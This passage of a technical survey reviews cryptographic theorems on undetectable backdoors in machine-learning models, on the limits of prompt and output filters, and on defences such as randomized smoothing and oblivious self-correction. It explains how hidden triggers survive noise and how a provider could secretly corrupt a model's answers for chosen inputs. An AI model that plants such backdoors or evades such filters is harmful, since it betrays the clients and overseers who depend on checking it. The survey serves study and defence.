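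Ball and colleagues also assume time-lock puzzles in their result on output filters. They show that every model has a counterpart with a similar running time that gives harmful answers, and that no efficient filter can distinguish these from the original model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. "Harmful" here refers to a standard constructed in the proof, which neither the model nor the filter can evaluate. A fifth theorem, on filters that rewrite prompts, assumes a watermark that survives the rewriting.

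Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no filter design works for every model, which is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, and a filter might still work well for a particular model.

### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove its effect. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, illustrates this with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few secret sums. To compute x + y safely, the user asks for (x + r) + (y − r) with several random values of r and takes the most common answer.

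The same idea works for a model that should compute a polynomial over a finite field. Suppose the polynomial has degree 3 and the model is wrong on at most one input in 12. The client picks a random line through the input, queries the model at four other points on it, and calculates the value at the input from the four answers. Each point by itself is uniformly random, so all four answers are correct with probability at least two thirds, and repeating the procedure makes errors rare. This defence needs no hardness assumption, but it works only for tasks with this kind of structure, and nobody knows whether ordinary language has it.

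Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask how much a defender gains from doing extra work after seeing the input. An earlier version by Gluch and Goldwasser was titled *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. In an ordinary defence, the defender publishes a model and a rule that flags suspicious inputs, while in an active defence, the defender also uses computation or fresh examples to process the inputs before answering.

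For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove without any hardness assumption that every task that is easy enough to learn has either a defence or a single attack that fools all defenders. Whichever exists needs roughly the square of its opponents' resources, for example 10¹² operations against 10⁶. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) had left a third possibility, a watermark that proves ownership of the model. Gluch and colleagues also give an explicit classification task with such an attack, which requires public-key encryption. An earlier example needed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows anyone to compute on encrypted data.

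Generative tasks, in which one input can have many correct answers, behave differently. Gluch and colleagues construct one in which an active defence succeeds and every ordinary defence with the same training budget fails. If training uses a million examples, the active defence needs on the order of 1,000 more once it sees the inputs, and then withstands attackers who also have about a million. Without this extra step, attackers with not many more than 1,000 examples can defeat every defence. A similar theorem holds for running time. Both depend on a long list of tools:

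- **Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption** allows computing on encrypted data and lets a name or address serve as the public key.
- **Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs** are short proofs that a computation is correct. Anyone can check them, and they reveal nothing else.
- **Non-parallelizing languages** are problems that many processors cannot solve much faster than one.
- **Incrementally verifiable computation** attaches a proof to a long calculation and updates it after each step.

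The constructions hide unforgeable tokens or long sequential calculations behind the encryption. Some of the tools rest on better-supported assumptions than others. Practical zk-SNARKs, for example, rely on idealised hash functions or on assumptions about what a cheating prover must know, and it is hard even to say what would refute an assumption of the second kind. Nobody has shown that the separation needs all four tools. The result for the classification task first assumed homomorphic encryption and later only ordinary public-key encryption, so some of the four may be needed only by the current proof technique.

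### Ranking the assumptions

The table lists the weakest assumptions first. Part of this order follows from theorems: public-key encryption implies one-way functions, and is itself implied by quadratic residuosity, by LWE, and by iO together with one-way functions. The rest is a judgement, since nobody knows, for example, whether iO would provide all four tools of Gluch and colleagues.

| Assumption | Result | Would a weaker assumption do? |
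|---|---|---|
| None | Degwekar and colleagues: a robust classifier exists but no efficient one, and examples are slow to generate | Nothing to weaken |
| None | Gluch and colleagues: every easily learnable classification task has a defence or an attack on all defenders | Nothing to weaken |
| One-way functions | Bubeck and colleagues, warm-up: a robust classifier exists but no efficient one, and examples are quick to generate | No, by the converse theorem |
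| One-way functions | Degwekar and colleagues: an efficient robust classifier exists but nobody can learn it | No, by the converse theorem, if examples are quick to generate |
| One-way functions | Ball and colleagues: no prompt filter works if model and sender share a secret | Not known |
| Exponentially hard one-way functions | Garg and colleagues: adversarial examples exist but are hard to find | Yes, ordinary one-way functions with longer signatures |
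| Public-key encryption | Ball and colleagues: no prompt filter works if the model has a public key | Not known |
| Public-key encryption | Gluch and colleagues: an explicit classification task with an attack on all defenders | Not known |
| Quadratic residuosity | Bubeck and colleagues, main result: an efficient robust classifier exists but nobody can learn it | Yes, one-way functions |
| LWE or learning parity with noise | Degwekar and colleagues: the same, although the learner can generate new examples | Not known |
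| Time-lock puzzles | Ball and colleagues: no fast prompt filter and no efficient output filter works for every model | For prompts, yes, if the model cooperates with the sender |
| One-way functions and iO | Christiano and colleagues: no efficient defence recognises triggers in general circuits | Not known, but P ≠ NP is necessary |
| Four advanced tools | Gluch and colleagues: for some generative tasks, only an active defence works | Not known |

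## Which results would fall if one of the assumptions were broken?

An algorithm that broke an assumption would remove the reason to believe that a backdoor based on that assumption is hidden. Whether the client could then find the backdoor would depend on the algorithm's input and running time.

### Losing a proof and gaining a detector

In the Fourier and ReLU networks, the rows of the first layer are samples of the hard problem. An algorithm that solves the problem at the network's dimension, number of rows and noise level can therefore detect the backdoor.

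For the Fourier network, such a detector would add and subtract rows, using an odd number in total and counting repeats, to look for a very short vector. In a backdoored network, each row's inner product with the key is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. An odd number of such values always combines to another one, as in 7.5 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 8.5, so the resulting vector's inner product with the key is at least about ½ in size. If the key has length 63, the vector must have a length of at least about 0.008. A clean network has no such limit, and some of its odd combinations are far shorter. If the detector finds one, it declares the network clean. With 1,000 input coordinates and errors of 10⁻¹⁰, it can use each row several million times before the errors make the result unreliable. The search is a short-vector problem in a lattice, so a fast and accurate enough lattice algorithm would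 expose the backdoor as well as remove the proof that it is undetectable.

An algorithm for planted clique would not directly expose the ReLU backdoor, because it takes graphs as input. The known reduction turns graphs into weights, but a detector built on that algorithm would have to turn weights into graphs.

If the signature scheme were broken, anyone who read the verification key in a model could forge a signature and get a working trigger. This would not let more people see the backdoor, because anyone who has read the key has already found the verifier in the code.

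A polynomial-time attack can break an assumption and still be too slow to use. An algorithm that solved the pancake problem in d¹² steps would invalidate the Fourier theorem, but at d = 1,000 it would need 10³⁶ steps, or about 2¹²⁰, so the backdoor would be as hard to find in practice as before. By contrast, known attacks threaten the 2026 implementation because its hidden dimensions are so small, even though the assumption is unbroken.

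### A large quantum computer

Shor's algorithm would break RSA and ECDSA signatures, the pairing assumptions behind the best-supported iO constructions, and the quadratic residuosity assumption behind Bubeck and colleagues' main result. Trainers of future models could switch to ML-DSA or SLH-DSA signatures. Degwekar and colleagues' task based on one-way functions can replace the one based on quadratic residuosity. For iO, the only replacements are the lattice-based candidates, which rely on much newer assumptions.

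The time-lock puzzle of Rivest, Shamir and Wagner would also fail. Solving it takes, say, a billion sequential squarings modulo N. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of N can shorten this to a few thousand multiplications, and a quantum computer could find those factors. A prompt filter with a quantum computer could then solve a puzzle that was meant to take it too long. Ball and colleagues' theorem based on time-lock puzzles would need a different puzzle, but their theorems based on one-way functions and public-key encryption would still hold.

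The Fourier backdoor's proof would still hold against quantum computers, because its lattice assumption already covers quantum algorithms. Only a fast quantum algorithm for both SIVP and GapSVP would contradict that assumption. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, or of an efficient quantum algorithm for planted clique, so the proofs for the collision and ReLU backdoors would also hold.

### A fast algorithm for learning with errors

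A polynomial-time algorithm for LWE would remove the evidence that the Fourier backdoor is hidden. It might not solve the pancake problem, because the reductions show only that CLWE is at least as hard as LWE. But by Regev's theorem, an LWE solver would give a quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in every lattice. If those vectors were short enough, the odd-combination test would work.

No replacement assumption is available for this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their method as a template for finding a distribution of weights that looks like the honest one and contains a secret that switches the features. They speculate that it could work with other distributions, but the cosine network needs a hidden periodic pattern, and the evidence that such patterns are hard to find comes from lattice problems.

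If LWE were broken, the collision backdoor would still be hidden, because the proof that backdoored and honest networks are close in distribution does not use LWE. But there would no longer be a proof that only someone with the trainer's secret can use the backdoor. If the algorithm that broke LWE also found short lattice vectors, anyone could produce collisions, even in honest networks, which contain about as many as backdoored ones.

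The effect on other results would be limited. A trainer could replace ML-DSA with the hash-based SLH-DSA. The iO constructions of 2022 and 2024 do not use LWE, and Degwekar and colleagues' task with exact equations also works with learning parity with noise. Gluch and colleagues' separation for generative tasks would be affected most, because the practical schemes for computing on encrypted data all rely on LWE or its structured variants.

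### A fast algorithm for planted clique

The ReLU backdoor would lose its proof. Choudhary and colleagues assume directly that sparse PCA is hard, so their theorem would still hold, but its assumption would lose its main supporting evidence. The remaining evidence would be the failure of known algorithms and the lower bounds for restricted families of algorithms. The networks would be no easier to inspect until somebody found an algorithm for sparse PCA.

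Replacing the sparse PCA weights with Gaussian pancakes would not repair the ReLU backdoor. The backdoor key works because the weight rows have extra variance along the hidden direction, and pancakes have almost exactly the variance of an ordinary Gaussian there. One-way functions and everything built from them would be unaffected, because one-way functions could be based on many assumptions other than planted clique.

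### A break of the assumptions behind iO

Breaking one obfuscation scheme would not affect the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues, which needs only that some iO compiler exists. The same holds for the theorem of Christiano and colleagues about recognising triggers. The break would matter for models that a trainer had already obfuscated with that scheme, though it might not expose anything in them. An attack breaks iO if it can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two specially chosen equivalent programs. This does not necessarily reveal a signature verifier inside a classifier, although recovering the original circuit would.

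The constructions of 2020, 2022 and 2024 all assume that learning parity with noise (LPN) modulo a large prime is hard, so a fast enough algorithm for that problem would leave all three without a security proof. An attack on pseudorandom generators in NC⁰ would affect only the first two, and an attack on sparse LPN would affect only the third.

Showing that no iO compiler exists would be much harder. Since iO would exist if P equaled NP, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

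If someone broke the backdoor's pseudorandom generator G, the proof would fail at its first step. But a detector would still have to extract the string r from the obfuscated circuit to test whether G had produced it.

### Without one-way functions

If one-way functions did not exist, the LWE and planted clique assumptions would be false and every signature scheme would be insecure. The checksum backdoor would still be hidden from queries, and the version with a random polynomial would still resist detection by observers who see a limited number of examples and cannot read the weights. Unconditional impossibility results would also stand.

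If one-way functions did not exist, most backdoors that are hidden from someone who can read the weights would become detectable. Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that one-way functions exist if two efficiently samplable distributions are statistically far apart but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Degwekar and colleagues' converse relies on this theorem.

To apply the theorem to backdoors, take a function f whose input is a coin b and a string of random bits r. If b is 0, f runs Train with the bits r and returns the clean model. If b is 1, it runs Backdoor and returns the backdoored one. Without one-way functions, a detector can invert f. Given a model, it finds a random pair (b, r) that would have produced this model, and it answers b. (An ordinary inverter may return an unrepresentative pair, but Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that, without one-way functions, an almost perfectly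 random one is also within reach.)

If only Backdoor could have produced the model, the detector always answers "backdoored". If honest training could have produced it too, the detector gives each answer in proportion to its probability. No detector's advantage can exceed Δ, the total variation distance between the two distributions. The inverting detector's advantage is at least about Δ², or 0.81 for Δ = 0.9. Inverting many times and taking the more common answer brings its advantage close to Δ. If one-way functions did not exist, unlimited computing power would therefore give a detector almost no additional advantage.

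For the Fourier backdoor, Δ is practically 1. With 1,000 input coordinates, 10,000 rows and a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, any particular key fits all the rows of a clean network with a probability of about 10^(−87,000), and fewer than 10^(13,000) keys differ enough to count separately. A clean network therefore almost never has a key. The obfuscated backdoor also has a Δ close to 1, because its circuit computes a different function from the clean one. Any assumption used to prove these backdoors undetectable must therefore imply one-way functions.

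The theorem requires that a program can generate both the training data and the model. This is not a problem for the Fourier and ReLU networks, since their first-layer weights do not depend on the data. The theorem also requires a detector that has the full description of the model. It therefore does not apply to testers who can only submit queries, which is why the checksum backdoor needs no assumption.

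The theorem does not rule out statistically hidden backdoors, such as Bogdanov and colleagues' collision backdoor, because their Δ is small, so even a perfect inverter would gain little from one model. However, such a backdoor cannot create a weakness that honest networks lack, because if honest networks rarely had a working key, a detector with unlimited time could tell the two kinds of network apart by searching for one.

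Keeping the key exclusive requires one-way functions, by the same argument that Rompel used for signing keys. Without them, an attacker could recover random bits that produce the delivered model, rerun Backdoor on those bits, and get a working key.

| What fails | What loses its support | Possible repair | What an outsider gains | What stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, ECDSA, pairings and factoring, through a large quantum computer | Signature backdoors with RSA or ECDSA; iO from pairings; main result of Bubeck and colleagues | Newer signatures; lattice-based iO candidates; a task based on one-way functions | Triggers, for those who can read the verification key | Fourier, ReLU and collision backdoors |
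| LWE, through a polynomial-time algorithm | Hiding of the Fourier backdoor; exclusive use of the collision backdoor | None known for either; other signatures for ML-DSA | Probably a detector for the Fourier backdoor, and collisions in honest networks too | Hiding of the collision backdoor; ReLU backdoor; iO constructions of 2022 and 2024 |
| Planted clique, through a polynomial-time algorithm | Hiding of the ReLU backdoor; main evidence for the Sparse Backdoor | Assume directly that sparse PCA is hard | Nothing, without an algorithm for sparse PCA | All results based on other assumptions |
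| One iO scheme | Models already obfuscated with it | Another scheme for future models | A detector, if the attack recovers the circuit | Theorems of Kalavasis and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues |
| One-way functions | All hiding from readers of the weights, unless it is statistical; exclusive use against them | None | A detector almost as good as one with unlimited time | Checksum backdoor; hiding of the collision backdoor; unconditional results |

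### Removing a backdoor without finding it

None of the assumptions rules out removing a backdoor, because removal is a different task from detection. A client who discards the model and trains a new one removes every backdoor without detecting any. Even if a treatment removed the backdoor with less computation than retraining, comparing the model before and after would not give the client a way to detect it, because the two versions would differ mainly on triggered inputs, and the client may be unable to produce one.

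A client who controls the random numbers can defend against the ReLU and collision backdoors as well as the Fourier backdoor. If the client draws the first-layer weights, it can compare the delivered layer with the original, and this check requires no hardness assumption. The trainer could still manipulate the later layers, so the client also needs evidence of honest training. Alam and Saalmann describe a trainer who attaches a short cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. If the client's data are private, the two parties can instead train the model together under encryption. Both methods depend on their own assumptions and require a lot of computation for large models, and neither prevents a provider from training on false data.

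In randomized smoothing, the client runs the model on several randomly noised copies of each input and takes the average or most common answer. This works well against a simple signature backdoor. If the noise corrupts each bit of a 512-bit signature with 1% probability, the whole signature survives in only 0.6% of trials. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code can make the trigger survive moderate noise.

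Another guarantee covers models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. It assumes that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed model's outputs for two inputs at distance r differ by at most about 3.8·r/σ. The average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, an average error of 0.1 grows to at most 0.3, and two inputs less than 0.065 apart get outputs that differ by at most 0.25. The bound on output differences holds for every such model, even one built maliciously, and the client can check the error bound on test data.

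A Fourier trigger with 100 hidden positions has length 20, about 300 times that distance. Smoothing fails against this trigger at every noise level, because adding the trigger reverses the score at every point, including all the noisy copies, and so reverses their average. Noise strong enough to prevent this would also erase the classifier's ordinary answers.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another gap. Suppose the US tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns, and the provider has secretly exempted some friends. The provider can corrupt the model on a whole neighbourhood around each friend's return. These neighbourhoods are too small to affect the accuracy check, but they contain every noisy copy of the friends' returns, so the smoothed model also gives the wrong answer.

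The method that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues presented at STOC 2025 queries the model at points far from the input in question. It is a version of the calculator trick, in which the user splits a sum into random parts. The output should have almost the same distribution whichever model the provider delivered, as long as that model is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The security assumption concerns only the true relation between inputs and labels, which must have a suitable structure and be outside the attacker's control. They show that no such method works for every distribution of data, but they do not know exactly which structure is necessary.

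When the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings, the defense uses the fact that every function is a weighted sum of parities. It requires every non-zero weight of the true function to have size at least τ. A sufficiently accurate model cannot move any weight by more than τ/2, so every parity in the true function still has a weight of size at least τ/2 in the model. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds these parities by querying the model, repeatedly splitting the set of parities and dropping the parts with too little total weight. The client then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh examples. The attacker's choices therefore have almost no effect on the result, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

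The method can take much less computation than training. For decision trees of depth log₂ n, the standard algorithm that learns from examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or roughly 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, while this method takes polynomial time. However, it works only if the delivered model is wrong on at most a fraction of order 1/n² of the inputs, or about one in a million for n = 1,000.

If the labels are close to a linear function of real-valued inputs, the client can repair the model's answers one at a time. As in the line method for polynomials over a finite field, the client queries the model at random points on a line through the input, but here two points are enough. The client uses the straight line through the two answers to estimate the value at the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point must by itself be uniformly distributed over the allowed region, so that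 the attacker cannot predict where the queries will fall. Picking points uniformly along the line would not achieve this. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half a radius of the center, but half the length of any radius does.

The number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs, n, and the client needs labelled data only for the accuracy check. But the extension magnifies errors by a factor of 20n. If a model estimates the tax due from 100 entries and the client wants answers within $100, the model must be within five cents on most returns. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined version that also uses labelled examples makes the error grow as about n^0.9 instead of n.

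For polynomials of degree 3 in 100 variables, four points per line are enough, whereas fitting a new polynomial would mean determining about 177,000 coefficients. The magnification is then at least about 10⁹, so the same $100 tolerance would require a model accurate to about a ten-millionth of a dollar.

These positive results do not conflict with the impossibility theorem of Christiano and colleagues because the two settings differ. In the theorem's game, the attacker chooses the function, the trigger is random, and the defender must judge the answer for one particular input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, nature chooses the function and the attacker chooses the input. The defender there needs only an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker could not noticeably influence.
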